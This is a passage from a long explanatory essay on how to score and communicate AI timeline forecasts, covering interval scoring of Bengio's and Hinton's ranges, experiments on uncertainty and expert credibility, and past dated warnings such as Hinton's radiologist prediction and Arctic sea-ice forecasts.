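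Alpha is the probability that the forecaster places outside the interval, which is 0.10 for a 90% interval. Each year of width then adds 1 point to the penalty, and each year by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front, so higher scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most later work uses a version where lower scores are better, as the penalty here does.

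Compare Bengio's range with a much bolder one, "2 to 4 years", also at 90%.

| Event comes in | Penalty for "5 to 20 years" | Penalty for "2 to 4 years" |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 15 + 20 × 2 = 55 | 2 |
| Year 4.825 | 15 + 20 × 0.175 = 18.5 | 2 + 20 × 0.825 = 18.5 |
| Year 10 | 15 | 2 + 20 × 6 = 122 |
| Year 25 | 15 + 20 × 5 = 115 | 2 + 20 × 21 = 422 |

The break-even point lies between year 4 and year 5, where both ranges miss. Setting 15 + 20(5 − x) equal to 2 + 20(x − 4) gives x = 4.825, or about four years and ten months. If both forecasters had spoken in August 2023, the bolder one would do better for any arrival before June 2028 and the more cautious one for any arrival after that. The break-even point comes slightly before Bengio's range opens because the penalty for missing soon cancels the narrower range's 13-point advantage on width.

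The penalty of 20 points a year is meant to encourage honest ranges. Suppose a forecaster considers moving the far end of her range from year 20 to year 21. The extra year adds 1 point to her penalty whatever happens, and removes 20 if the event comes later than that. The move lowers her expected penalty only if she thinks the chance of so late an arrival is above one in twenty. The same reasoning applies at the near end, so she minimizes her expected penalty by leaving 5% on each side, which gives her true 90% interval. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

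Someone who believed the lognormal curve would expect a penalty of about 20 for Bengio's range of "5 to 20 years" and about 141 for "2 to 4". The penalty for "0 to 100 years" would be 100 if the event came at any time before 2123. Bengio's range would have a lower penalty than that unless the event came in the first nine months or after more than 24 years.

A method whose intervals are narrow on average doesn't necessarily score well. Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of making 95% intervals on 100,000 simulated forecasts. All three methods' intervals contained the outcome about 95% of the time, but the method with the narrowest average interval did not get the best score, because it shrank its intervals almost to a point when the outcome was hardest to predict. A scientist who names a single year because the public wants one makes a similar mistake.

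A single date needs a different measure, because a person who names a year rarely means that it is 90% certain. Gneiting recommends the continuous ranked probability score for comparing single dates with ranges. It measures how far a whole probability curve is from the outcome, and for a single date it equals the number of years by which the date misses. The median of Bengio's curve is August 2033. If human-level AI arrives that month, the date scores a perfect 0 and the curve scores about 1. If it arrives three years later, the date scores 3 and the curve 1.8. The date scores better only if human-level AI arrives within about 13 months of it, which has a one-in-five chance under the curve.

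So on accuracy alone, a person as unsure as Bengio was should expect to score better by giving the range. An audience that prefers precise answers may judge by other standards. The interval score also treats being a year too early and a year too late as equally bad, but a government preparing for the event would not.

### A range can open too late

A range can be shown wrong at its near end first, by an arrival that comes too early, though discussion of failed warnings usually focuses on the far end, when the last year passes and nothing has happened. The 18 months that frightened Hinton, in the remarks Sanganee printed, end in May 2028, just as the range he gave in May 2023 begins. An arrival in February 2028 would come three months before that range begins and two and a half years before the start of the range he gave in Las Vegas.

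If Hinton's ranges were scored as 90% intervals, which he never called them, the first would get a penalty of 20 and the second a penalty of 65. The difference is entirely because he repeated the same number of years in 2025.

Bengio's 2023 curve gives even less probability to what Christiano now thinks possible. Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 if nobody slowed down. The curve gives less than a 2% chance of even human-level AI in the same twelve months. Bengio may well have changed his mind since, but if superintelligence does arrive by then, his 90% interval will have failed because it started too late. People would probably forgive that more readily than a false alarm, although it does more harm to anyone who used the near end of the range as a deadline for preparing.

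### Forecasters who expect a later date

Other forecasters think a range is more likely to fail at its far end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The panel included AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

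Both medians are later than the end of Bengio's range and of every "5 to 20 years" range that Hinton has given. The medians understate the gap because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Interpolating gives about 27% by August 2043, against 95% on Bengio's curve. This estimate is rough, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people, but no reasonable way of combining them would bring the two forecasts close together.

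The target events differ, however. The institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. An AI about as good as an ordinary accountant, translator or programmer would fall well short of that standard. The experts' median is 17 years later than the median of Bengio's curve. In the 2018 poll of AI conferences, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of human tasks added 25 years, so the wording alone could account for the whole disagreement.

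A difference in definitions can't explain the disagreement between Hinton and the superforecasters. In Las Vegas, he was talking about AI that vastly outsmarts people, which is harder to build than anything in the institute's definition, so his dates should have been later than theirs. Instead, his range ends two years before their median for the easier event.

The panel also made a short-term forecast that is easier to check. It predicted the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, the record measured by the testing organisation METR was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.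 Most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year had happened within 18 days. This is one narrow measure and only weak evidence about 2050, but it gives some reason to suspect that the panel's longer-term forecasts are also too slow.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

This arithmetic assumes that people will agree on when the event happened. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a February 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that the event had already happened. By reasonable standards, they wrote, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, explains that they take general intelligence to mean breadth and depth of ability. On their view, a system does not have to be perfect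 or able to do everything, and no human is.

If they are right, Bengio's range would be one of the worse forecasts in the field, though few people would have called it rash in 2023. Human-level AI would have existed no later than two and a half years after his post, so his range would have missed by at least two and a half years on the early side, for a penalty of 65 or more. On the lognormal curve, the chance of arrival by that date was about one in 2,000.

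Under other definitions, Bengio's range could still be right. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes a scale on which current AI counts as "emerging" AGI but not yet as "competent", with "expert" and "superintelligent" grades above that. He also quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". An arrival in 2031 would fall well within Bengio's range. By the institute's definition and its experts' median, the arrival date is 2050, seven years after the range ends. The same forecast can therefore be judged too late, correct or too early depending on the definition of AGI, without any new evidence.

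Johnson, writing for the University of California about the Nature comment, traces the debate back to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass as human in a written conversation. In August 2023 Bengio wrote that the top systems were already "essentially passing the Turing test". In the same post he put human-level AI at least five years away, so he must have meant something more demanding than passing that test. He thought deliberate reasoning was still missing, but he gave no measure of how much of it would be enough.

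That lets both sides argue backwards from the result they want. If AI in 2043 is brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at running a small business, Bengio's admirers could honestly say that human-level AI came years ago, and his critics could just as honestly say that it never came. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from below but whose edge they can't find once the mist begins. He would set the bar somewhat higher than Chen and colleagues do, but in Forethought's essay he grants that people can already debate whether AGI has arrived.

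A speaker can prevent much of this by naming a test and a judge beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute did so by tying its question to a written definition and to the agreement of more than half of its panel. The panel might recognise AGI a few years late or split over a borderline case, but its votes could still be counted. Bengio could have done something similar in 2023 by adding one sentence, without changing either end of his range.

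## Experiments on whether ranges keep an expert's credibility

On accuracy alone, a forecaster as unsure as Bengio does better to give a range than a single year. But listeners first decide whether to believe a scientist when they hear the forecast, long before anyone can check it, and they may decide again once the outcome is known. Psychologists have tested both judgments, and the same wording can hurt a speaker's credibility in one and help it in the other. Most of these experiments are about unemployment figures, ball games, floods and icy roads, so applying their results to AI takes some inference.

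### Trust when the forecast is made

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough comparison of ranges with verbal caveats. It reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people recruited online read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Every version gave a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. One group saw only the estimate, a second also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how trustworthy they found the number and the writers of the report, on a scale from 1 to 7.

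| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Best estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Best estimate with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by one point, or three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect for psychology. It lowered trust in the writers by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

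Across four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range lowered trust in the number by an average of 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.03. A verbal caveat lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. They also tested a live article on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Readers of a version that said unemployment had risen to an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as readers of the other versions did. But a range did not significantly raise trust in any of the five experiments. On this evidence, vague wording lowers trust a good deal more than a numerical range does, which favours "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence" over "quite soon, though it's hard to say".

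Hinton and Bengio each gave a range without a best estimate in 2023, a format that did worse in the third experiment, which compared eight wordings. Some readers were told only that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000". This lowered their trust in the number by about half a point, whereas giving the same range with a best estimate of 116,000 did not lower trust significantly. Trust in the civil servants responsible for the figure stayed about the same in both cases. If people respond to AI timelines the same way, an audience that hears "5 to 20 years" will doubt the estimate somewhat but not the scientist, and adding "most likely about 10" would remove some of the doubt.

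Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished between giving a range and admitting personal doubt in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People forecast an uncertain event, such as the result of a game, after hearing from an advisor, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisors. They marked advisors down for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most participants who had to choose picked the advisor whose advice included some uncertainty.

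In a May 2023 post, Hinton gave a range and added "but without much confidence" in the same sentence. Going by these studies, the range didn't hurt his credibility, but the added phrase may have. An experiment by Løhre and Teigen, summarised in a set of slides by Juanchich (2024), suggests that the harm may be smaller for him than for most people. Listeners generally trusted "it is very uncertain" more than "I am very uncertain", but not when the speaker was an expert. The experiment compared two ways of expressing doubt, so it doesn't show whether Hinton would have been more credible if he had expressed none.

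Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, tested whether people act on advice that comes with an interval, rather than whether they like it. The 12 studies had 17,615 participants, who were paid for accuracy. In a typical study, people predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw a statistical model's best prediction, say 45 points. Half of them also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. They then chose whether to stake their bonus on their own number or the model's. In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more inclined to follow the advice when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always significant. It made no difference whether the interval was 75% or 95%. One study asked about deaths from COVID-19 in the United States by a future date, which is closer than football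 to a forecast about AI.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may use an interval to check their own guess. Someone who privately expects human-level AI in sixty years learns from Bengio's interval that he thinks this is very unlikely. If he had said only "2033", they could have assumed he thought sixty years was perfectly possible.

### Both ends of the range

Of these experiments, the closest in subject to an AI warning is about sea level rise. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, gave a nationally representative sample of Americans a scientific forecast of the rise. Some people read only the most likely figure, some also read the worst case, and some also read both the worst and best cases. Adding both cases to the most likely figure raised trust in the scientists and acceptance of what they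 said, but adding only the worst case did not.

Half the respondents then read one more sentence, which warned that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways" (Stanford News, 2019). The share with high trust in the scientists was 4.9 percentage points lower in this group than among people who had read only the most likely figure. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post on the research, concludes that scientists should separately weigh each kind of uncertainty they disclose instead of treating uncertainty as simply good or bad for them.

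The Future of Life Institute's retelling of AI timelines, "in as little as five years", resembles the version that gained nothing in the sea level experiment, since it gives only the alarming end. Hinton's remark that nobody really knows resembles the sentence about storm surge, because he warns that the range might not hold without saying by how much. Bengio also allowed that his range might be wrong, but he put the chance at 10%.

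Averages can hide opposite reactions. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score low on a test of reflective thinking take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tend to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation looks predictable. The same research found that advisors looked more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Hinton's confidence does vary, and he has said "may well", "a good chance", "perhaps" and "just a wild guess" about different events. Only someone who follows him closely would notice, though, since headlines usually report one forecast at a time.

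### When people prefer the narrow wrong answer

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) gives a reason for caution about ranges, though the evidence so far makes them look safe. In three studies, people ranked estimates of the same quantity by preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Respondents saw two answers, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", learned that the correct number was 159, and said which answer was better. According to *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 90% chose "140 to 150", although only "50 to 300" included the correct number.

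Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off. People want an estimate to be accurate, but they also want it to tell them something. To measure inaccuracy, they divide the error by the width that the speaker claimed:

normalised error = |true value − midpoint| ÷ width

The narrow answer has a midpoint of 145, which is 14 away from the truth, and a width of 10, so its normalised error is 1.4. The wide answer has a midpoint of 175, which is 16 away, and a width of 250, so its normalised error is only 0.06. Suppose that listeners also count width against an answer, and that this penalty grows with the natural logarithm of the width, so that every doubling adds the same amount. The logarithms of 10 and 250 are 2.3 and 5.5, so the wide answer has 1.34 fewer units of error but 3.2 more units of width. In this model, anyone who gives a unit of width at least 0.42 times the weight of a unit of error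 will choose the narrow answer, as nine out of ten respondents did.

Their choice of the narrow answer was defensible. It missed the truth by nine countries, but its midpoint was slightly closer than the wide answer's. If both answers had been 90% intervals, the narrow one would have done better even on the interval score, with a penalty of 190 against 250.

The same calculation applies to the bold forecast of "2 to 4 years" and Bengio's "5 to 20". A listener with a weight of 0.42 would prefer the bold forecast if human-level AI arrived at any time up to about five and a half years after both men spoke, even though Bengio's range would be right and the bold forecast wrong for the last six months of that period. If it arrived in year 10, the bold forecast would have a normalised error of 3.5 against Bengio's 0.17, and the same listener would prefer Bengio's. Listeners who like narrow answers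 would therefore favour a narrow forecast that missed slightly, but not one that missed by a lot, at least if the logarithm is a fair guess at how people feel about width.

The upper figure is six times the lower one in the United Nations answer, "50 to 300 countries", and four times in Bengio's range, "5 to 20 years". A finance minister with a five-year plan may find the two about equally unhelpful, though others could object that Bengio's range is more useful.

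Yaniv and Foster also note that a forecaster gets credit for being informative as soon as people hear the forecast, but gets credit for being accurate only when the outcome is known. With the United Nations question, the delay was a few seconds. With AI timelines it could be twenty years, and during that time a scientist who gives a wide range would look less useful than one who names a date.

That pressure affects what experts say as well as how people receive it. In one of the 1997 studies, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for intervals that they were 95% sure contained the answers to general knowledge questions. Only 43% of the intervals did. To reach 95%, the median person would have had to make them 17 times as wide. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers too precise for their own confidence, even when they were free to choose the precision,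 apparently because a very coarse answer seemed not worth giving. Being allowed to say "don't know" let them avoid this. Hinton's range "without much confidence" could be an instance of the same problem. A scientist being interviewed can hardly give an extremely wide range, although that might be closer to what he thinks. These findings are a reason not to assume that a range is wide enough merely because it sounds wide, but they don't show that Bengio's 90% interval is too narrow, since he was not answering trivia questions.

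These results differ from those of Gaertig and Simmons partly because the comparisons differ. Gaertig and Simmons compared a best guess with the same best guess plus an interval, so the interval could only add information. Yaniv and Foster compared a narrow range with a very wide one, and the wide one told people less. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) proposed another explanation, that people distinguish between what somebody could know and what depends on chance. On this account, an expert may look better giving a single figure for the first kind, such as the number of United Nations members, and a range for the second, such as the score of tomorrow's game. People could put the arrival of human-level AI in either group. Those who think the laboratories know their own schedules may hear a range as ignorance or evasion, while those who think the date depends on discoveries nobody has made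 yet may hear it as honesty.

### After a forecast seems to have failed

Trust after an apparent failure matters more for a warning that may have to be repeated for decades. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, measured this trust by asking people to rate an expert before and after learning what happened. In their first experiment, 291 people read about a volcanologist who said either that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, or that there was a 20% likelihood of it, or both. The lava then did travel that far. The expert lost credibility in every version, most after saying only "unlikely" and least after giving only the number. Neither forecast was strictly wrong, since things with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

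The second and third experiments tested ranges, using a flood and a forest fire. Among 243 people, an expert who had said "10 – 30% likelihood" lost as much credibility as one who had said 20%, and both did better than one who had said "unlikely". Among 246 others, the width of the range, 10 to 30% or 15 to 25%, made no significant difference. Before the outcome, no wording had a reliable advantage in any of the three experiments.

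Jenkins and colleagues tested ranges of probability, so their finding is not about ranges of time such as "5 to 20 years". The difference matters because a single event can be checked against a range of dates, such as 2028 to 2043, but a single flood can't show whether "10 to 30% likelihood" was right. The finding applies more directly to Hinton's "10% to 20%" chance of extinction, and suggests that he neither gains nor loses much credibility by saying that instead of 15%. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed even for ranges of probability. They cite work by Dieckmann and others on a forecast of a terrorist attack, in which people blamed an analyst less, and found him more credible, if he had given a range instead of a single percentage.

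*Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2020) examines why "unlikely" does so badly at preserving an expert's credibility. It attributes this to the phrase's direction, meaning which outcome the phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so people feel misled if it happens. "A small chance" draws attention to the event happening, even though the probability is about the same. A poster on this work (Jenkins and Harris, 2018) describes an experiment with 436 people that also included likely events that failed to happen. When a predicted flood did not come, an expert who had called it a "good chance" lost more credibility than one who had called it "not entirely definite". When improbable events did happen, the direction of the phrase had no significant effect on credibility, though it still affected how correct people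 thought the expert had been.

Hinton used the phrase "a good chance" in April 2025 for superintelligence within ten years. In the pilot studies for the poster, people took it to mean about 80%. If he meant something like even odds, much of his audience will have heard a far firmer forecast than he intended. And if superintelligence hasn't arrived by April 2035, he will have used the kind of phrase that did worst in the experiment. It isn't clear that a number would have been safer. Jenkins and Harris note that numbers have a consistent advantage over words for improbable events but not for probable ones, such as the one Bengio put at 90%.

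Sah and colleagues (2013) describe experiments by Tenney and others in which people judged eyewitnesses who turned out to be wrong about something. The error badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness but did much less harm to one who had sounded unsure. Hinton's "without much confidence" may therefore have hurt his credibility in 2023 but may help protect it in 2043 if his forecast proves wrong. By Yaniv and Foster's measure, giving a range should also make a miss less damaging. If human-level AI arrives in February 2046, the middle of Bengio's range will have been off by ten years. The range is fifteen years wide, so the normalised error would be about 0.7. A scientist who had said "2036", and meant that year, would also have missed by about ten years, but with a claimed precision of one year, so the normalised error would be about 10. These figures follow from the formula, which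 Yaniv and Foster tested on people comparing estimates, not on people deciding whether to listen to someone again.

### False alarms

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied the effects of repeated false alarms by having participants decide whether to salt a town's roads in winter. On each trial, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice on whether to salt. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the advice to salt turned out to be unnecessary.

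When false alarms were more frequent, people followed the advice less and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, and slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not noticeably improve compliance or decisions. Adding the probability of freezing improved both. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) concluded that authorities should include a probability in warnings of snow and ice.

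Hinton's forecasts for human-level AI are too far apart and too long-range to produce this effect soon, but his deadlines for action could. In 2026 he gave politicians a year or two to act, without giving a probability for what would happen if they didn't. If he sets the same deadline again in 2028 and 2030, and each passes without the harm he warned of, the public's experience will be similar to hearing three forecasts of ice, each followed by a mild night. Christiano's 10% for the next year protects his credibility better, provided people hear the figure along with the warning.

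However, part of the benefit in the experiment may have come from practice. A participant who saw many forecasts could learn that a 20% chance of freezing usually meant a dry road and a 90% chance usually meant ice. People can't get this practice with warnings about AI, because nobody can learn from experience how often a 10% chance of an AI takeover comes true.

Some evidence also suggests that mistakes hurt experts' credibility less than the experts fear. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describe investors who keep following financial gurus whose predictions are no better than chance. They ran three experiments to find out why people stay so optimistic about their advisors. If that optimism extends to Nobel laureates, a missed date may hurt Hinton's credibility less than the flood experiments suggest, and it would matter less whether he gives a date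 or a range.

### From ball games to human-level AI

AI forecasters already use this research. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, from a group that studies AI timelines, sums up van der Bles and colleagues with the advice that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." But all the figures in that research described the past or present, and van der Bles and colleagues caution that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future. Giving a range for AI timelines could therefore reduce credibility more than the small amount they found. This objection applies less to the studies by Gaertig and Simmons and the one on sea level, which asked about future events.

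The long wait to learn whether an AI forecast was right is a bigger problem for the reassuring results. In the football studies, most people who chose between their own prediction and a model's knew that the game was at most a few days away. Gaertig and Simmons mention earlier research in which people preferred overconfident advisors to well-calibrated ones, at least when they could not easily find out who had been accurate. People judging AI timelines are in that position. An analyst who announced in 2023 that human-level AI would come in 2033 could look more expert than Bengio for ten years before the date arrived.

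The long wait before AI forecasts can be checked also makes the results on failed forecasts less applicable to them. Jenkins and colleagues showed participants a prediction and told them a screen or two later what the lava had done, while the exact words were still fresh. By 2043 few people will remember Bengio's 90%, and many will never have known it. A range can protect a speaker's credibility only with people who know he gave one, so readers who learned only the 2028 date from a news report may hold Hinton to that year.

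Jenkins, Harris and Lark, LeClerc and Joslyn, and Yaniv and Foster all measured reactions to failure using outcomes that participants could not dispute, such as the announcement that there were 159 member countries or that the lava had passed the 3.5-kilometre mark. Their results may not apply to forecasts of human-level AI, because some scientists say it arrived by early 2026 and others expect it around 2050. When people can choose which outcome to accept, a scientist's admirers will tend to choose one that makes the forecast right. A wide range helps them because more of the rival dates fall inside it.

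Hinton's fame also sets him apart from the sources in these experiments. Participants judged "an expert", "the writers of this report" or a statistical model, and had little but the wording to go on. People who hear Hinton also know about his Nobel Prize, his departure from Google and perhaps his politics. The wording probably matters less to them, so both the benefits and the costs found in these experiments are likely to be smaller. The BBC readers provide some evidence of this, because they already trusted the national statisticians (5.28 out of 7 on average) and the range did not change their trust. Van der Bles and colleagues also looked for an effect of political attitudes, in an experiment on migration figures with a sample that matched the British population by age, gender and region. People who were favourable to immigration trusted the figures more, but a range had the same effect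 on trust whatever people's attitude to immigration. By analogy, someone who thinks AI warnings are hype would distrust Hinton from the start and would not distrust him any more for saying "5 to 20".

The finding that width hardly matters is the one most likely to fail for AI timelines. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. Halving the width raised trust slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but doubling it did not lower trust. Their explanation is that people could not tell whether a given range of unemployment was wide or narrow. People do know how long fifteen years is, so they can tell how much "5 to 20 years" leaves open. To test width in years, the unit Hinton and Bengio used, researchers could rerun Menon and Zhang's survey on AI job losses with ranges of different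 widths around the same middle year, and add a question about trust in the forecaster.

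## Earlier scientific warnings with dates or ranges, and what became of them

Forecasts can take decades to test, and by then journalists, opponents and the forecasters themselves have retold them many times. Four older warnings show what can happen to dates and ranges in that time. Hinton gave one himself, about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The others concern Arctic sea ice, the warming that carbon dioxide causes, and a great earthquake long expected in Japan.

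### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, but added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." A radiology resident quotes these words in The New Republic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that Hinton sounded extraordinarily confident. Bengio was on stage with Hinton, and nobody there objected.

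The extra five years in Hinton's range made no difference to his advice. Becoming a radiologist in the United States takes ten or eleven years after college, so a student who started in 2016 would have qualified in 2026 at the earliest, when even the later date was close.

Deep learning beat radiologists at some tasks well within five years. CheXNet, a program from 2017, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most such programs answer one question about one kind of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. In 2025 they still covered only a small fraction of everyday imaging work. A 2026 article in Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds doctors' performance. His prediction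 came true years early if he meant particular image-reading tasks, but if he meant every kind of scan, he was wrong about 2021 and, on the evidence from 2025, probably wrong about 2026 as well.

The advice turned out badly under either reading. The number of practising radiologists in the United States rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, slightly faster than the population, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports growth of about 10% over the ten years since the talk, average pay of $571,000 in 2025, and 7,469 open posts in May 2026. Government statisticians expect employment in radiology to grow by another 5% between 2024 and 2034, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Radiologists also adopted AI over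 the same years. CNN counted 1,041 radiology products among the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with US approval, and by one estimate, 48% of radiologists used some AI in their practice in 2024.

Several things kept radiologists employed while the software improved. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Doctors also ordered more scans because they became cheaper and faster. These factors fall outside computer science, and Gans argues that Hinton's expertise covered his prediction of what AI could do but not his advice to stop training radiologists.

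If hospitals had followed the advice and admitted no trainees from 2017, the country would now be missing five years' worth of new radiologists. It had 1,090 training posts a year in 2010, and at that rate the gap would be about 5,500 people, or one in seven of the 2022 workforce. Bengio's lesson from Szilard, that caution means taking precautions while still uncertain, assumes that the precaution does less harm than it guards against, but this one would have done a great deal of harm.

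Hospitals did the opposite and had 1,449 training posts by 2025. The resident in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Applicants for first-year diagnostic posts fell from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,741 in 2026, and the vendor blog RT Medical lists uncertainty about AI as a possible factor. Hinton's Toronto talk probably had little to do with the decline, which began seven years later, after ChatGPT had prompted many people to think about AI and jobs. Programmes still filled 97.6% of the posts.

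Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023 he gave AI another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, which means 2033 to 2038. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises another event, where he said he had been off by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years gives 2031, two years before the start of his 2023 range.

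Hinton gave his fullest account in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He called the forecast "a bad prediction" and said he had been "way early". He had not expected cheaper readings to lead to so many more scans. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who disliked talking to people and so took a job where he only interpreted scans. Hinton now described the forecast as being for "about 5 years", so even he had dropped the ten-year end of his range.

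Other people had long since dropped the ten-year end of Hinton's forecast about radiologists. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) gives only five years. Knowable Magazine does the same, and also changes "do better than radiologists" to replacing them. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions the longer period but writes "10 at most", which turns an admission of doubt into a firm limit. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) says only "soon". A reader on the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* kept the longer period and calculated that the forecast would come due in November 2026, a date that has now passed too.

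The most telling example is the resident in The New Republic, who quoted Hinton's hedge in full and still wrote, after eight years, that the prophecy "clearly did not come true", although Hinton's wording gave it two more years. There was little chance that readers who never saw the hedge would allow for it. Listeners most likely discounted the hedge because Hinton first called five years obvious and then mentioned ten as an afterthought, which made the longer figure sound like an excuse. "Five to ten years" might have been received better, but only until this autumn, when the ten years end.

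By 2026, Hinton's forecast was being used to argue against regulating AI. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) wrote that Hinton had predicted the end of radiology as a profession within five years. Bolt asked why anyone should trust politicians and activists who wanted sweeping bans and knew even less than Hinton, if Hinton could be so wrong about a neighbouring field. This is a fair point about forecasts of employment, which depends on insurers and patients as much as on software. It is weaker against forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which Hinton has made too early as well as too late. He expected AI to read scans sooner than it did, but until 2023 he also thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away.

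Hinton kept his standing with officials after his forecast failed. A photograph in Jones' article shows him briefing senators at the Capitol six days after Bolt's article appeared. He had won a Nobel Prize between the forecast and the briefing.

### Arctic summer sea ice

Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, gave a series of dates for the first summer without sea ice in the Arctic. According to a 2016 newspaper article reposted by Mojbred, he predicted in 2007 that the ice would be gone by 2013. In a 2012 email to the Guardian, quoted by Carbon Brief, he wrote that he had long expected the collapse in 2015–16 and that it "will probably be complete by those dates". Climate Code Red (2012) quotes him more flatly as saying "it will be all gone by 2015". In 2014 he told a conference that the Arctic would be ice-free by 2020, according to Atlas Obscura's *Climate Scientist Claims the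 Arctic Could Be Ice-Free This Summer*. In August 2016 he changed the date to 2017 or 2018.

Wadhams changed the event he was predicting along with the dates. Most researchers call the Arctic ice-free when less than a million square kilometres of ice is left, because some ice remains along the northern coasts for years after the open ocean has cleared. According to Climate Home News, Wadhams explained in 2016 that he meant only that the central Arctic would be ice-free, so that a ship could cross the North Pole. That could happen with a good deal of ice remaining elsewhere.

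The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had been far less specific. Its 2007 report said that in some projections late-summer ice disappears almost entirely "by the latter part of the 21st century". Wieslaw Maslowski, a modeller whose work Wadhams relied on, was more specific than the panel but less so than Wadhams, giving 2016, plus or minus three years. A Californian newspaper's headline called the 2016 date "84 years ahead of schedule", as Carbon Brief noted, which treats the panel's vague half-century as a prediction for the year 2100.

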